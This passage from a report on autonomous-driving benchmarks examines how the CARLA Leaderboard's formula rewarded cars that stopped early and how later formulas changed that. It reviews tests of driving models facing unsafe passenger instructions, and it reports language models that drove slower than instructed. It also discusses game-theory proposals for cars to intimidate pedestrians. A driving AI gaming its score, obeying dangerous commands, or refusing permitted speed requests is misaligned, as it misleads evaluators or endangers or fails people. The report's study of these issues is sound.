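| Scenario timeout | 0.4 | 71 |
| Driving too slowly | up to 0.4 per quarter of the route | 71 or more |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 |

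A scenario timeout happens when one of the staged situations along the route blocks the car for four minutes. The simulator then applies a penalty and lets the car continue.

A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, while a car that hits nobody but stops permanently 45% of the way through scores 45. The simulator ends a route once the car has taken no action for 180 seconds. This shutdown has no penalty coefficient, so a frozen car loses points only for the part of the route it hasn't covered.

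Suppose a car has completed 45% of its route with a clean record and can continue only by taking some chance p of hitting a pedestrian. If it drives cleanly after that, its expected score is 100 − 50p. Even if it were certain to hit the pedestrian, it would score 50 by continuing and 45 by stopping. If it had completed 80% of the route, continuing would score higher than stopping as long as p was below 40%. If it could avoid the risk entirely by waiting out the four minutes, it would still score higher by going unless p was above 57%. These thresholds are far above the 2 in 100,000 cap on collision risk used as an example earlier.

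These figures slightly understate how much a collision lowers a car's score. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that a simulated car that hits something often gets blocked or times out, so it loses route completion as well. Teams changed how their cars drove to suit an earlier version of this benchmark score, although the score is a way of ranking software and developers don't have to program a car to maximise it.

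### Penalties for driving slowly

A car can lose more points for driving slowly than for hitting a pedestrian. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the simulator compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles and applies a penalty of up to 0.4. A car that hits nobody but receives the maximum speed penalty all four times scores 38, while a car that keeps up with traffic and hits one pedestrian scores 50.

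The organisers explain this penalty only briefly, saying they expect a car to keep a minimum speed in line with the traffic around it. They added it and the scenario timeout in version 2.0. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, which includes neither, a car could crawl along the whole route without losing a point, provided it arrived before the simulation timed out. Since a crawling car has fewer collisions, a score without such a penalty would favour crawling. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), who built the *Bench2Drive* benchmark on the same simulator, complain that the Leaderboard's heavy infraction penalties encourage overcautious driving.

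Some penalty for slowness therefore seems reasonable, but other vehicles' speed is a questionable standard near pedestrians. On the school street, a car driving carefully at 20 km/h could lose points if other drivers kept to 30 km/h, but would lose none if they had also slowed down.

### Why the formula changed in March 2025

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the previous formula, which multiplied penalties together. Each pedestrian collision multiplied the score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light by 0.7. For a car that finishes its route, the two formulas treat the first pedestrian alike and differ on the rest:

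| Pedestrians hit | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 |

Multiplying meant that a car could lose more by driving on than it gained. Each extra kilometre added a little route completion, but an infraction on that kilometre reduced the score for the whole route. According to CARLA's announcement of the change, teams had worked out that the best approach was to end the simulation partway, and they were putting effort into finding the best moment to stop instead of improving their software.

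Two leading entries in the 2024 competition describe how they did this. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, the winner among cars that navigated without a detailed map, had their car stop for good after a preset distance. They submitted it with several distances:

| Car stops after | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

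The car waited until it was steering almost straight before stopping, so that it wouldn't be hit while stopped in the middle of a junction. The difference between the last two rows is probably noise, because three repeat submissions at each distance averaged 5.9 and 5.8. The winning car scored 6.87 out of 100 and covered an average of 18% of each route.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested the same software with and without early stopping on 20 public routes averaging 12 km. Stopping after the first kilometre or so raised the score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the car covered only 11% of the distance instead of 69%. They calculated from their car's infraction rate that the best place to stop on a route of about 10 km was after 1.18 km. They noted that no good entry on the Leaderboard had covered more than about 18% of the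 distance, and concluded that all of the good entries were stopping early, whether or not their developers had intended it.

### Whether early stopping still pays

A simple model shows why the old formula rewarded stopping and how much of that incentive the new one removes. The calculation is this report's own, not one from CARLA or the competing teams.

Suppose a car hits pedestrians at random, at a constant rate averaging λ per full route, and commits no other infractions. If it stops for good after a fraction x of the route, the number of pedestrians it has hit, N, follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent random events) with mean λx.

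Under the old formula the score is 100x multiplied by (½)ᴺ. The average of (½)ᴺ is e^(−λx/2), so the expected score is

100x · e^(−λx/2).

The expected score rises until the car has completed a fraction x = 2/λ of the route and then falls, where λ is the average number of pedestrians hit per full route. If λ is four, the car scores highest by stopping halfway.

Under the new formula the score is 100x/(1 + N). For a Poisson count with average m, the average of 1/(1 + N) is

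Σ e^(−m) · mⁿ/n! · 1/(n + 1) = (1/m) · Σ e^(−m) · mⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! = (1 − e^(−m))/m,

where both sums run over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here m is λx, so the x in front cancels and the expected score is

100 · (1 − e^(−λx))/λ.

As the car drives on, x grows, e^(−λx) shrinks, and the expected score rises. This is true for any λ, so in this model a car always gains by going further, however dangerous the route. With λ = 4, the two formulas give:

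| Car stops after | Average number of people hit | Old expected score | New expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the route | 1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Half | 2 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| The full route | 4 | 13.5 | 24.5 |

Four pedestrian collisions per route is about the right equivalent for all infractions combined in this competition, though it would be an extraordinary rate for a real car. When Zimmerlin and colleagues' car kept driving, its penalty factor averaged 0.04, equivalent to between four and five pedestrian collisions under the old formula.

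The gain from continuing the route can be tiny, though. If a car hits ten people per full route on average, its expected score is 9.9 at halfway and 10.0 at the end, so it gains less than a tenth of a point over the second half, while hitting five more people on average. Developers still have a good reason to make the car safer, because halving a high collision rate nearly doubles the score.

A car that keeps track of its own collisions can still gain by stopping early, although according to CARLA early stopping will "no longer be valid". CARLA's claim is right for a car that stops at a point fixed in advance. With λ = 4 again, a car that has reached halfway without hitting anyone does better to stop, because it scores 50 by stopping and can expect only 43 by finishing the route. A car that has already hit one person by then does better to go on, because it scores 25 by stopping and can expect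 28 by finishing. Stopping only when the record is clean at halfway raises the average score only slightly, from 24.5 to 25.5, and the advantage disappears if the car hits two people or fewer per full route on average.

### Other ways to remove the incentive

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of the total. If a car drives further at the same infraction rate, its penalty stays the same while its route completion rises, so its score increases in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this version for long routes because the official score at the time could fall as a car completed more of the route.

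However, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian becomes much smaller on a long route. With the original factor of 0.5, a car that finishes a 10 km route after hitting one person has a rate of 0.1 collisions per kilometre and scores 100 × 0.5^0.1, or 93. Zimmerlin and colleagues also tried a harsher factor of 0.1, which gives 79. CARLA's formula gives 50. All three remove the reason to stop at a preset distance, but they deduct 7, 21 or 50 points for the same collision. The size of the penalty is thus a separate choice, and none of the documents justifies its figure.

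### NAVSIM

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, is far stricter about collisions. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, explain, the car receives real sensor data from one moment and plans a path, and the software works out what would happen over the next four seconds. The score for each scene runs from 0 to 1:

collision × road area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

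The collision term is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The road-area term is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the time stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise, and comfort is also scored as either 0 or 1. Progress is measured as a fraction of the distance that a strong conventional planner could safely have covered.

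A single at-fault collision with a road user therefore reduces the score for the scene to 0, however much progress the car makes. A car that stands still throughout, stays clear of everyone and never brakes gets no points for progress but keeps the other 7 of the 12, for a score of 0.58. The CARLA Leaderboard ranks these cars in the opposite order, giving 0 out of 100 to a car that never moves and 50 to one that finishes after hitting a pedestrian.

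Dauner and colleagues score progress so that the car has to advance along its route. They compare its progress with that of a reference planner, which is fairer to a careful car than CARLA's standard. If a visible pedestrian forces the reference planner to slow down too, the car loses few points by slowing. It would still lose points for slowing beside the van if the reference planner didn't account for children it couldn't detect.

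Averaging scores across scenes weakens the rule against collisions. A collision reduces a scene's score to zero however much progress the car makes, but extra progress in other scenes can make up for the loss. Suppose one car scores 0.90 in every scene and hits nobody. A second car makes 12 percentage points more progress, which raises its score to 0.95 in scenes without a collision, but it hits somebody in one of every 25 scenes. Its average is 0.91, so it ranks higher.

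The test also covers only some of the ways a car can hit a pedestrian or delay its passenger. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a car that is keeping to one lane away from a junction, the car isn't considered at fault and loses no points under the collision term. Four seconds is also too short to distinguish a car that pauses sensibly from one that will still be behind the van ten minutes later. Researchers now also use a second version, NAVSIM-v2, which has a revised score. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) is one paper that uses it.

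A strict rule like NAVSIM's zero for collisions is much easier to apply to short tests than to CARLA's long routes, where it would work badly with current software. In the model above, a car that averages four collisions per route would finish a route without a collision less than 2% of the time, so nearly every completed route would score zero and the ranking would depend mostly on luck. Cars would also benefit from stopping early again. This car would do best to stop after a quarter of the route, which would give it an expected score of 9 instead of 2.

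### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive uses short tests within CARLA. Because scores on long routes varied too much, Jia and colleagues divided the driving into 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations, such as a pedestrian crossing from between parked cars. In their example, a car covers 90% of a route three times, running no red lights, then one, then two. Because the penalties multiply, each additional red light lowers its score considerably, from 90 to 63 and then to 44.

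The benchmark's two main results are a driving score and a success rate. The driving score uses the older, multiplied penalties, so a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route gets 50 for it. The success rate is the share of routes on which the car arrives in time without any infraction. Either hitting a pedestrian or running a stop sign makes a route a failure, and *PlanT 2.0* notes that the success rate doesn't account for how severe a failure is.

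The driving score therefore includes partial credit for a bad trip, while the success rate counts every failure as zero. Zimmerlin and colleagues' car had a driving score of 84 and a success rate of 67%. Since every successful route scores 100, its failed routes must have averaged about 52. A car could average 50 on its failed routes by hitting a pedestrian on each but finishing, or by hitting nobody and getting stuck halfway, so the two results together don't show which kind of failure occurred.

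Jia and colleagues also report success by skill, such as merging and emergency braking, but the emergency-braking group mixes pedestrians with vehicles that cut in or brake suddenly. Their separate efficiency measure, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, is more useful. The public *Bench2Drive* ranking lists 42 systems by driving score alone, with the best at 89.07.

### What a single average hides

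Three very different cars could each average 75 on CARLA's current formula:

| Car | Route completion | People hit per 100 routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every route but hits one person on every second route | 100% | 50 | 75 |
| Hits nobody but gets stuck three quarters of the way along | 75% | 0 | 75 |
| Hits nobody and finishes, but drives rather slowly | 100% | 0 | 75 |

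The third car's slowness penalties total a third of a point per route, about a fifth of the maximum. Most people would let this car drive past a school but would keep the first car off the road.

Changing the formula can also change how real systems rank. *DriveMLM* (2023) compared driving systems by driving score and by miles per intervention, a measure that required each car to complete every route. ThinkTwice had a higher driving score than InterFuser but fewer miles per intervention, because it often crossed the stop line and CARLA deducted very little for that.

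A collision count also doesn't show how the car avoided hitting people. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained their car to imitate a rule-based driver that uses the simulator's own data, including the positions of pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. This driver originally slowed down before a pedestrian came into view, but they changed it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a clearly visible pedestrian. The rule-based driver hit no more people than before, and cars trained on its example hit about a quarter as many as before, probably because they could now see the pedestrians they were learning to brake for. This is a clear improvement on the benchmark, but the score doesn't account for the fact that braking late on a real street leaves less room for a wet road or a slow reaction.

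Reporting collisions and delay separately would take little extra work. The Leaderboard's results file already lists each pedestrian collision and the simulated duration of each route, and the overall results give infractions per kilometre. However, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* reported in 2023 that papers usually left out the Leaderboard's secondary measures because those measures were known to be computed incorrectly.

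A competition needs a single score to choose a winner, so its organisers must decide how much a collision lowers that score. But a regulator or city deciding whether to allow a car near schools has no reason to accept the organisers' weighting. If pedestrian collisions per kilometre, impact speeds and travel times were reported separately, it could set limits on collisions and impact speeds before considering travel time.

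## Simulation: cars that take instructions from their passengers

The cars in these benchmarks had a route but no passenger, and developers decided how much progress mattered before each test began. A passenger who can say "hurry" can influence that during the trip, so the car has to judge whether the request is safe at that moment. "Speed up to 10 m/s" (36 km/h) is reasonable on an empty main road, but on the school street it would break the 30 km/h limit. By the earlier formulas, the car would still be moving at about 31 km/h when it hit the child who runs out 7 metres ahead.

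Older driving software used explicit rules to decide when to override a command, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues explain in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026). A route planner might issue the command "turn left", and a separate program checked it against the traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles before the car moved. If somebody was crossing, the car waited. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and written or spoken instructions and outputs driving actions. It has no separate checking program, so it must learn from recorded driving when to override a command. The recordings show what the driver did, but not whether the driver was following a command or overriding it. According to Xie and colleagues, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already put such a model in customers' cars, and the chip company NVIDIA is bringing another to a Mercedes-Benz.

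### Requests that adjust a conventional planner

The passenger has more limited influence in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), where an ordinary planner controls the car and a language model changes the planner's settings. The planner samples many possible sequences of steering and acceleration, predicts the path each would produce, and scores the paths with a weighted sum. When the passenger makes a request, the language model sets six of the weights to whole numbers from 1 to 10 and picks a target speed. It then describes the change in everyday words, and the planner keeps its old settings until the passenger agrees.

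Two penalties in the sum depend on collision risk. One grows with the calculated chance of a collision, and the language model can change its weight. The other is very large and applies once that chance passes 5%, and no request can alter it. This second penalty acts almost like a hard constraint on the weighted sum. But the 5% limit is loose, at 2,500 times the cap of 2 in 100,000 used as an example earlier, and below it a passenger's hurry can still be weighed against other people's safety.

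The researchers tested passenger requests on a car merging into a lane of moving vehicles. After "We are very late, please be quick", the weight on speed was 9, compared with 7 after a request to drive normally. The target speed was 20 m/s instead of 10, and the adjustable weight on risk was 5 in both cases. Both merges took 10.0 seconds, and average speed rose only from 3.50 to 3.52 m/s, because the surrounding traffic limited the car's speed. After "Be conservative", the merge took 10.4 seconds.

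The only collision happened in a different test, in which the car was on a ramp and had to let another vehicle pass before merging. The researchers gave the language model a description of a later moment, when the car had already merged and faced no immediate risk, and the resulting settings made it accelerate into a crash. When they used a cautious description before the merge and the assertive one afterwards, the car merged safely. The fixed penalty should have applied throughout, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't explain why it failed to prevent the crash. Perhaps once every sampled path exceeds 5%, they all carry the same penalty, so it no longer helps the planner choose between them. A passenger who wrongly says "it's clear, go" could mislead the model in the same way. The researchers reported no pedestrians in the tests.

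### A learned policy with fast, comfort and stop commands

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use reinforcement learning to train one policy to drive fast and another to drive comfortably. Both also learn to stop on command. A language model classifies each spoken request as fast, comfort or stop.

At each one-second step, the fast policy earns up to 3 points for driving close to the speed limit, and the comfort policy earns up to 1.5. Both lose 50 points for a collision and 10 for failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing. The total is a weighted sum, so only the relative sizes of these rewards and penalties matter. The penalty for failing to yield cancels the reward from about seven seconds at the speed limit under the comfort policy and about three under the fast policy, so asking the car to hurry roughly halves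 the relative weight of that penalty.

To teach the car to yield, the researchers first penalized it for not braking within a set distance of a crossing, but it either stopped too early or learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They then had the simulator place an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line whenever it detected a pedestrian, so that the car would brake as it does behind a queue of vehicles.

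Each policy drove 25 runs along a simulated road with two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing without lights. Neither had a collision. The fast policy averaged 4.51 m/s and the comfort policy 4.40 m/s. Based on the published step counts, the trip of about 1.5 km took 352 seconds with the fast policy and 362 with the comfort policy. The fast policy therefore saved the passenger ten seconds in six minutes, but it reduced the average gap to the car in front from 6.4 seconds to 3.0. With so few runs, each policy's true collision rate could still be as high as one in nine runs. Braoui and colleagues do not report how often the car yielded to pedestrians.

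The language model sorted 32 of 33 sample requests correctly. Its one mistake was probably the worst it could have made: it classified a request to stop as a request for comfort. The car also asks the passenger to confirm every request, including "stop", before acting on it. At 30 km/h, it travels about 8 metres for each second it waits for an answer. If the car can't do as the passenger asks, it explains why, for example that it is slowing for a traffic light.

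### Unsafe instructions at dangerous moments

In both of those designs, engineers kept passengers from changing some of the safety terms. Xie and colleagues study models with no such protection. They took 30 situations from the Bench2Drive benchmark, with five routes for each, and wrote an unsafe instruction for every route. The instruction arrives just as the danger does, and the car receives no other directions. For example, the car might be told to speed up to 15 m/s when a pedestrian is crossing. The same instruction would be harmless on an open highway, so a model can't pass the test by refusing certain phrases.

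They compared their own model, SafeDriveVLA, with SimLingo, a 2025 model from the group behind CarLLaVA. SimLingo accepts a tag that tells it to put either instructions or safety first. The results on the 150 routes were:

| Model | Collisions | Traffic violations | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, no tag | 66 | 60 | 36.7% | 72.8 |
| SimLingo, told to follow instructions | 166 | 57 | 12.7% | 56.3 |
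| SimLingo, told to be safe | 60 | 61 | 38.0% | 72.8 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 38 | 9 | 67.3% | 85.9 |

When told to follow instructions, SimLingo averaged more than one collision per route. Telling it to be safe gave barely better results than giving it no tag. SafeDriveVLA had 37% fewer collisions than SimLingo did when told to be safe, and it succeeded on far more routes. It still had 38 collisions on 150 routes, or about one for every four routes.

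On the standard Bench2Drive test, which has no unsafe instructions, SafeDriveVLA succeeded on 68% or 69% of routes, almost the same as on the test with unsafe instructions. SimLingo succeeded on 66% or 67% of routes on the standard test, but on at most 38% with unsafe instructions. The unsafe instructions therefore seem to cause few of SafeDriveVLA's failures and many of SimLingo's. The comparison is rough because the standard test has more routes and gives directions in another form.

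### Three modes and a prediction

Before choosing a movement, SafeDriveVLA selects one of three modes: follow the instruction, follow it cautiously, or override it. To train this choice, the researchers labelled recordings of an expert driving program by what the program did over the next 2.5 seconds. On an ordinary stretch of road, a car that holds its lane above 6 m/s without slowing much counts as following. A car that stays stopped, or brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² without moving sideways, counts as overriding. Anything else counts as cautious, so driving past the parked cars at a steady 30 km/h is following, while driving past them at 20 km/h is cautious.

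The labels record what the expert did but not why, a limitation Xie and colleagues acknowledge. On 600 images held back from training, the model's chosen mode matched the label 90% of the time. The figure for left turns was only 77%, possibly because the correct choice depends on subtle cues about oncoming traffic.

The driving model also receives input from a separate network, which predicts how the current scene would change over 2.5 seconds if the car carried out the instruction at once. The prediction is a compact numerical summary. If the instruction is to move left and a van is alongside, the summary should indicate that the van would be much too close, and the driving model can override the instruction before the car starts to move left.

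To test how much information these summaries contain, the researchers trained a detector to pick out hazards. Given one scene with a hazard two seconds ahead and one without, the detector ranked them correctly 74% of the time using the predicted summary, compared with 65% using the current scene alone and 79% using the real future scene. The prediction is useful, but a car that relied on it alone would miss many hazards.

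The prediction has a more serious gap when the passenger asks the car to hurry. The network represents each manoeuvre by one average path, which leaves out the requested speed, so "speed up to 15 m/s" and "keep to 8 m/s" produce identical predictions in the same scene. The paper leaves this for future work, but whether the car can stop for a child depends on its speed.

They also tested the model with the new parts removed:

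| Version | Collisions under unsafe instructions | Traffic violations | Safe instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither modes nor prediction | 46 | 47 | 55% |
| Modes only | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| Modes and prediction | 38 | 9 | 83% |

SafeDriveVLA had 22 fewer collisions than the safety-first SimLingo. A version without the modes or the prediction already had 14 fewer, and adding those two parts removed the other eight. The modes reduced traffic violations much more than the prediction did, and the prediction mostly made the car more likely to follow passengers' instructions.

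### Why obedience needs a test of its own

A car that ignored every instruction would score well when the instructions were unsafe. The last column of that table comes from a second test designed to detect this. Its 210 routes have green lights and no traffic or pedestrians, so the car should carry out every instruction.

SimLingo obeyed between 52% and 56% of these instructions, depending on its tag, but never changed lanes when told to. If it also failed to change lanes when that was dangerous, the unsafe-instruction test would have counted those failures as good judgement. SafeDriveVLA obeyed 83% of the instructions, including about two thirds of those to change lanes. With modes but no prediction, it obeyed only 60%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution when the car can't predict whether an instruction will work out.

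Speed is again the exception. SafeDriveVLA missed the requested speed by 4.28 m/s on average (about 15 km/h), while SimLingo missed by 1.3 to 1.7 m/s. Some of SafeDriveVLA's safety may therefore come from following speed instructions badly. A car that stays at 5 m/s when its passenger asks for 10 is safer near a pedestrian whether or not it has recognised the danger. Even together, the two tests can't separate poor instruction-following from hazard recognition, because one has no hazards and the other has no safe instructions to speed up.

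*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests obedience more strictly. It starts a car twice from the same scene with conflicting but safe instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, and counts the pair as a success only if the car carries out both. Across six models in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a run that failed. SimLingo, for example, succeeded on 7.8% of individual instructions but only 1.0% of pairs. In many cases the car may have done what it would have done without the instruction, although a model might also understand both instructions and be unable to perform one of them. A car that appears to refuse a dangerous instruction may also not be responding to the instruction.

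### How many of the conflicts involve pedestrians

Only three of the 30 situations in the unsafe-instruction test, or 15 of the 150 routes, explicitly involve a pedestrian. In a fourth, an unspecified object crosses the road. If that object is a person, the total rises to 20 routes. Xie and colleagues don't say what the cars hit, so SafeDriveVLA's 38 collisions could include a pedestrian on all of the 15 pedestrian routes or on none of them. The headline result is therefore mainly evidence about conflicts with vehicles and obstacles.

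One of the three situations resembles the school street, with a pedestrian crossing from beside parked vehicles while the car receives an instruction such as to speed up to 10 m/s. Five of the 150 routes cover this situation, and a separate result for them would be more useful here than the total. On another 15 routes with deliberately malicious instructions, SafeDriveVLA's driving score fell about half as much as SimLingo's.

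Language2Drive has six cases in which the passenger's request conflicts with safety, and none of their descriptions mentions a pedestrian. Two ask the car to park in an occupied space. The others ask it to overtake dangerously, follow another car by less than a second, drive at 14 m/s or more despite a speed restriction, and cut in unsafely. Six models tried each case once. They carried out the dangerous request in only 3 of the 36 runs, but they met the safety conditions in only 7. Five of those 7 runs were by LMDrive. SimLingo never carried out the dangerous request, but it never met the safety conditions either.

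A car can fail to obey a dangerous request and still drive dangerously. Only three runs met all of the test's requirements, and in all three the right response was to refuse. All 24 runs that required a fallback or a safer alternative failed. Six cases are far too few to rank the models, since one case changes a model's result by 17 percentage points. They also can't show how often such models would accept dangerous requests in general.

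### Language models that drive slowly when told to be quick

A car can also drive more cautiously than its instructions require. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small language models drive on a simulated highway. At each step, the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes, then chose whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. Its written instructions were to put safety first but drive at about 30 m/s whenever that was safe.

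The model Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94 of 100 runs on one version of the highway. It averaged about 20.5 m/s, a speed score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (20 m/s) to 1 (30 m/s), and never changed lanes. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided collisions in 79% of runs there and averaged about 26.4 m/s, a speed score of 0.64. Given a speed of 25 m/s and a clear six seconds ahead, both language models chose to do nothing, though the instructions allowed them to speed up.

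Driving slowly worked partly because a car at the simulator's lowest speed rarely interacts with other vehicles. It worked less well when the car had to merge. Gemma3-12B then avoided collisions in 75% of runs, about the same as the trained policy's 73%, while the other model, Qwen3-14B, did so in only 31%. This kind of caution means driving slowly whatever the situation. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the much larger models of late 2026 may behave differently. The simulation had no pedestrians. A car that always drove slowly would presumably protect them well, but it wouldn't follow any request to hurry.

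### Instructions without real passengers

Researchers wrote the instructions in all these tests, and many sound unnatural. Several of the unsafe ones end with "ignoring other factors", which few passengers would say. A late passenger is more likely to say "hurry" or "can't you go any faster?", without naming a speed or a manoeuvre.

Short instructions may be harder for a model to use. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026), in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, gave a vision-language model instructions to go with recordings of real drives and measured how closely its planned path matched the human driver's. After they removed the most extreme errors, instructions of up to four words put the path about 11% further from the driver's than no instruction did, while instructions of nine words or more brought it slightly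 closer.

Annotators wrote those instructions, so they didn't come from passengers either. The annotators watched each recording and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to produce that movement. Every instruction therefore matches something a human driver had just done, so few were probably dangerous. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues told the model to put the passenger first "unless it is unsafe", but they scored only how closely its path matched the recorded one, so the study doesn't test whether the model made that exception correctly.

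The timing of the instructions is also artificial, because on each of the 150 routes a bad instruction comes at the worst possible moment. None of these studies measured how often real passengers say "hurry" just as a child steps out, so 38 collisions on 150 routes can't be converted into a risk per trip. That risk would also depend on what passengers learn from using the instruction. If "hurry" saves them ten seconds in six minutes, they may stop saying it or say it more forcefully.

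Two of the designs also rely on the passenger to check what the car has understood. In a simulation, the researchers supply the passenger's answer, but a real passenger might agree without listening, or might be asleep, drunk or on the phone. Braoui and colleagues judged their car's explanations by reading examples, and no passenger heard one during a ride. Their tests therefore don't show whether someone who is late for work would accept the explanation that the car is slowing for a crossing, ask again, or switch to another company.

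## Experiments and surveys: how pedestrians and passengers respond to a cautious car

Pedestrians, like passengers, notice how a car behaves and adjust to it. A pedestrian who finds that the car always stops may stop waiting at the kerb. If enough pedestrians do this, putting them first will delay the passenger more than it does in tests where pedestrian behaviour is fixed.

### The crossing game

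In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) made this prediction by treating a crossing as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the car's occupants both want to go first, but they would much rather give way than collide.

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Millard-Ball. Each cell gives the pedestrian's loss in seconds, then the car's, meaning the loss to its passenger and operator. A side that gives way loses 5 seconds. A collision counts as a loss of 1 million seconds for the pedestrian and 100,000 for the car.

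| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1,000,000 and 100,000 | 0 and 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, one in which the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going, and one in which she steps out and the car gives way.

In another equilibrium, both sides act at random. If the pedestrian steps out with probability q, the car loses an average of 100,000q seconds by keeping going and 5 by giving way. These losses are equal when q is 1 in 20,000. By the same reasoning, the car keeps going 1 time in 200,000. The car and pedestrian would collide about once in 4 billion encounters, but nearly every time they would both stop and lose 5 seconds.

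The table can't show which equilibrium a street will settle into. Millard-Ball says in his summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that on most streets pedestrians give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. With the numbers above, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing to stop. A pedestrian who thinks human drivers are less reliable than that will wait, and drivers can expect this.

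If the car is certain to give way, the "keeps going" column no longer applies. The pedestrian then loses nothing by stepping out and loses 5 seconds by waiting, so in the only remaining equilibrium she steps out and the car stops. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes the same contrast in Millard-Ball's model, where the pedestrian yields to a human driver but asserts her right to cross in front of a self-driving car.

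Pedestrians may step out in front of an autonomous car even if it has no rule that it must always yield. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the pedestrian moves first and the car then brakes or continues. Solving such a game starts with the last decision, which is the car's. With the losses in the table, a car that can still stop for somebody already in the road loses 5 seconds by stopping and 100,000 by driving on, so it stops. The pedestrian can work this out beforehand, so she steps out.

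However, the prediction depends on the car having room to brake and on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. Millard-Ball raises the second condition, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Suppose the two kinds of car look alike, self-driving cars always stop, and human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times. With the losses in the table, a pedestrian should keep waiting until more than 95% of cars drive themselves.

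Millard-Ball expects this to make self-driving cars slow in dense city centres and to shift some trips to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off the pavements and enforcing jaywalking laws, or by giving more of the street to people on foot. The delay to passengers therefore depends on street design as well as on how the car drives.

### Whether a car needs to pose a threat

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single choice with a series of choices. Its model, Sequential Chicken, divides each side's path to the collision point into boxes. On every turn, both sides simultaneously choose whether to move one box or two. The model assigns a small penalty to the time lost by slowing down and a much larger one to reaching the collision point together.

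Fox and colleagues solve the game backwards from the collision point, so each choice takes account of everything that could follow. In the solution, both sides choose at random whether to slow down, and become more likely to do so as they get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the game ends and the faster one goes first. There is always a small chance that neither slows in time, so they conclude that if position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both sides must include some chance of a collision.

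Camara and Fox (2022) claim in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a car which always yields will never make progress through a series of pedestrians, so it needs a credible threat of imposing some penalty on them.

"Never" is true only if pedestrians keep arriving without a break and every one of them goes first. Suppose a car meets 50 people waiting to cross during a trip, and each one who steps out delays it by 5 seconds. The trip takes about four minutes longer if they all step out, and 25 seconds longer if one in ten does. The passenger would certainly notice a four-minute delay, but the car would still complete the trip.

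A car's mistakes can also deter pedestrians, even if it is programmed always to stop for them. With the losses in the table, a pedestrian who knows there is a 1-in-200,000 chance that the sensors will miss her has as much reason to wait as if there were the same chance that the car was programmed not to stop.

Camara and Fox agree that deliberately provoking crashes would be unethical, so they look for milder penalties. They mention horns and jets of water, but they explore having the car come uncomfortably close to pedestrians. This would replace a rare serious harm with frequent small ones. They admit that it is unclear whether even small penalties would be legal, and that the law might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as murder.

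Crowding pedestrians would also be hard to reconcile with the British draft principle that cars should be considerate around them. It seems plainly wrong on the school street, because it works only if the pedestrian understands the threat and can step back in time.

### Pedestrians facing a real vehicle

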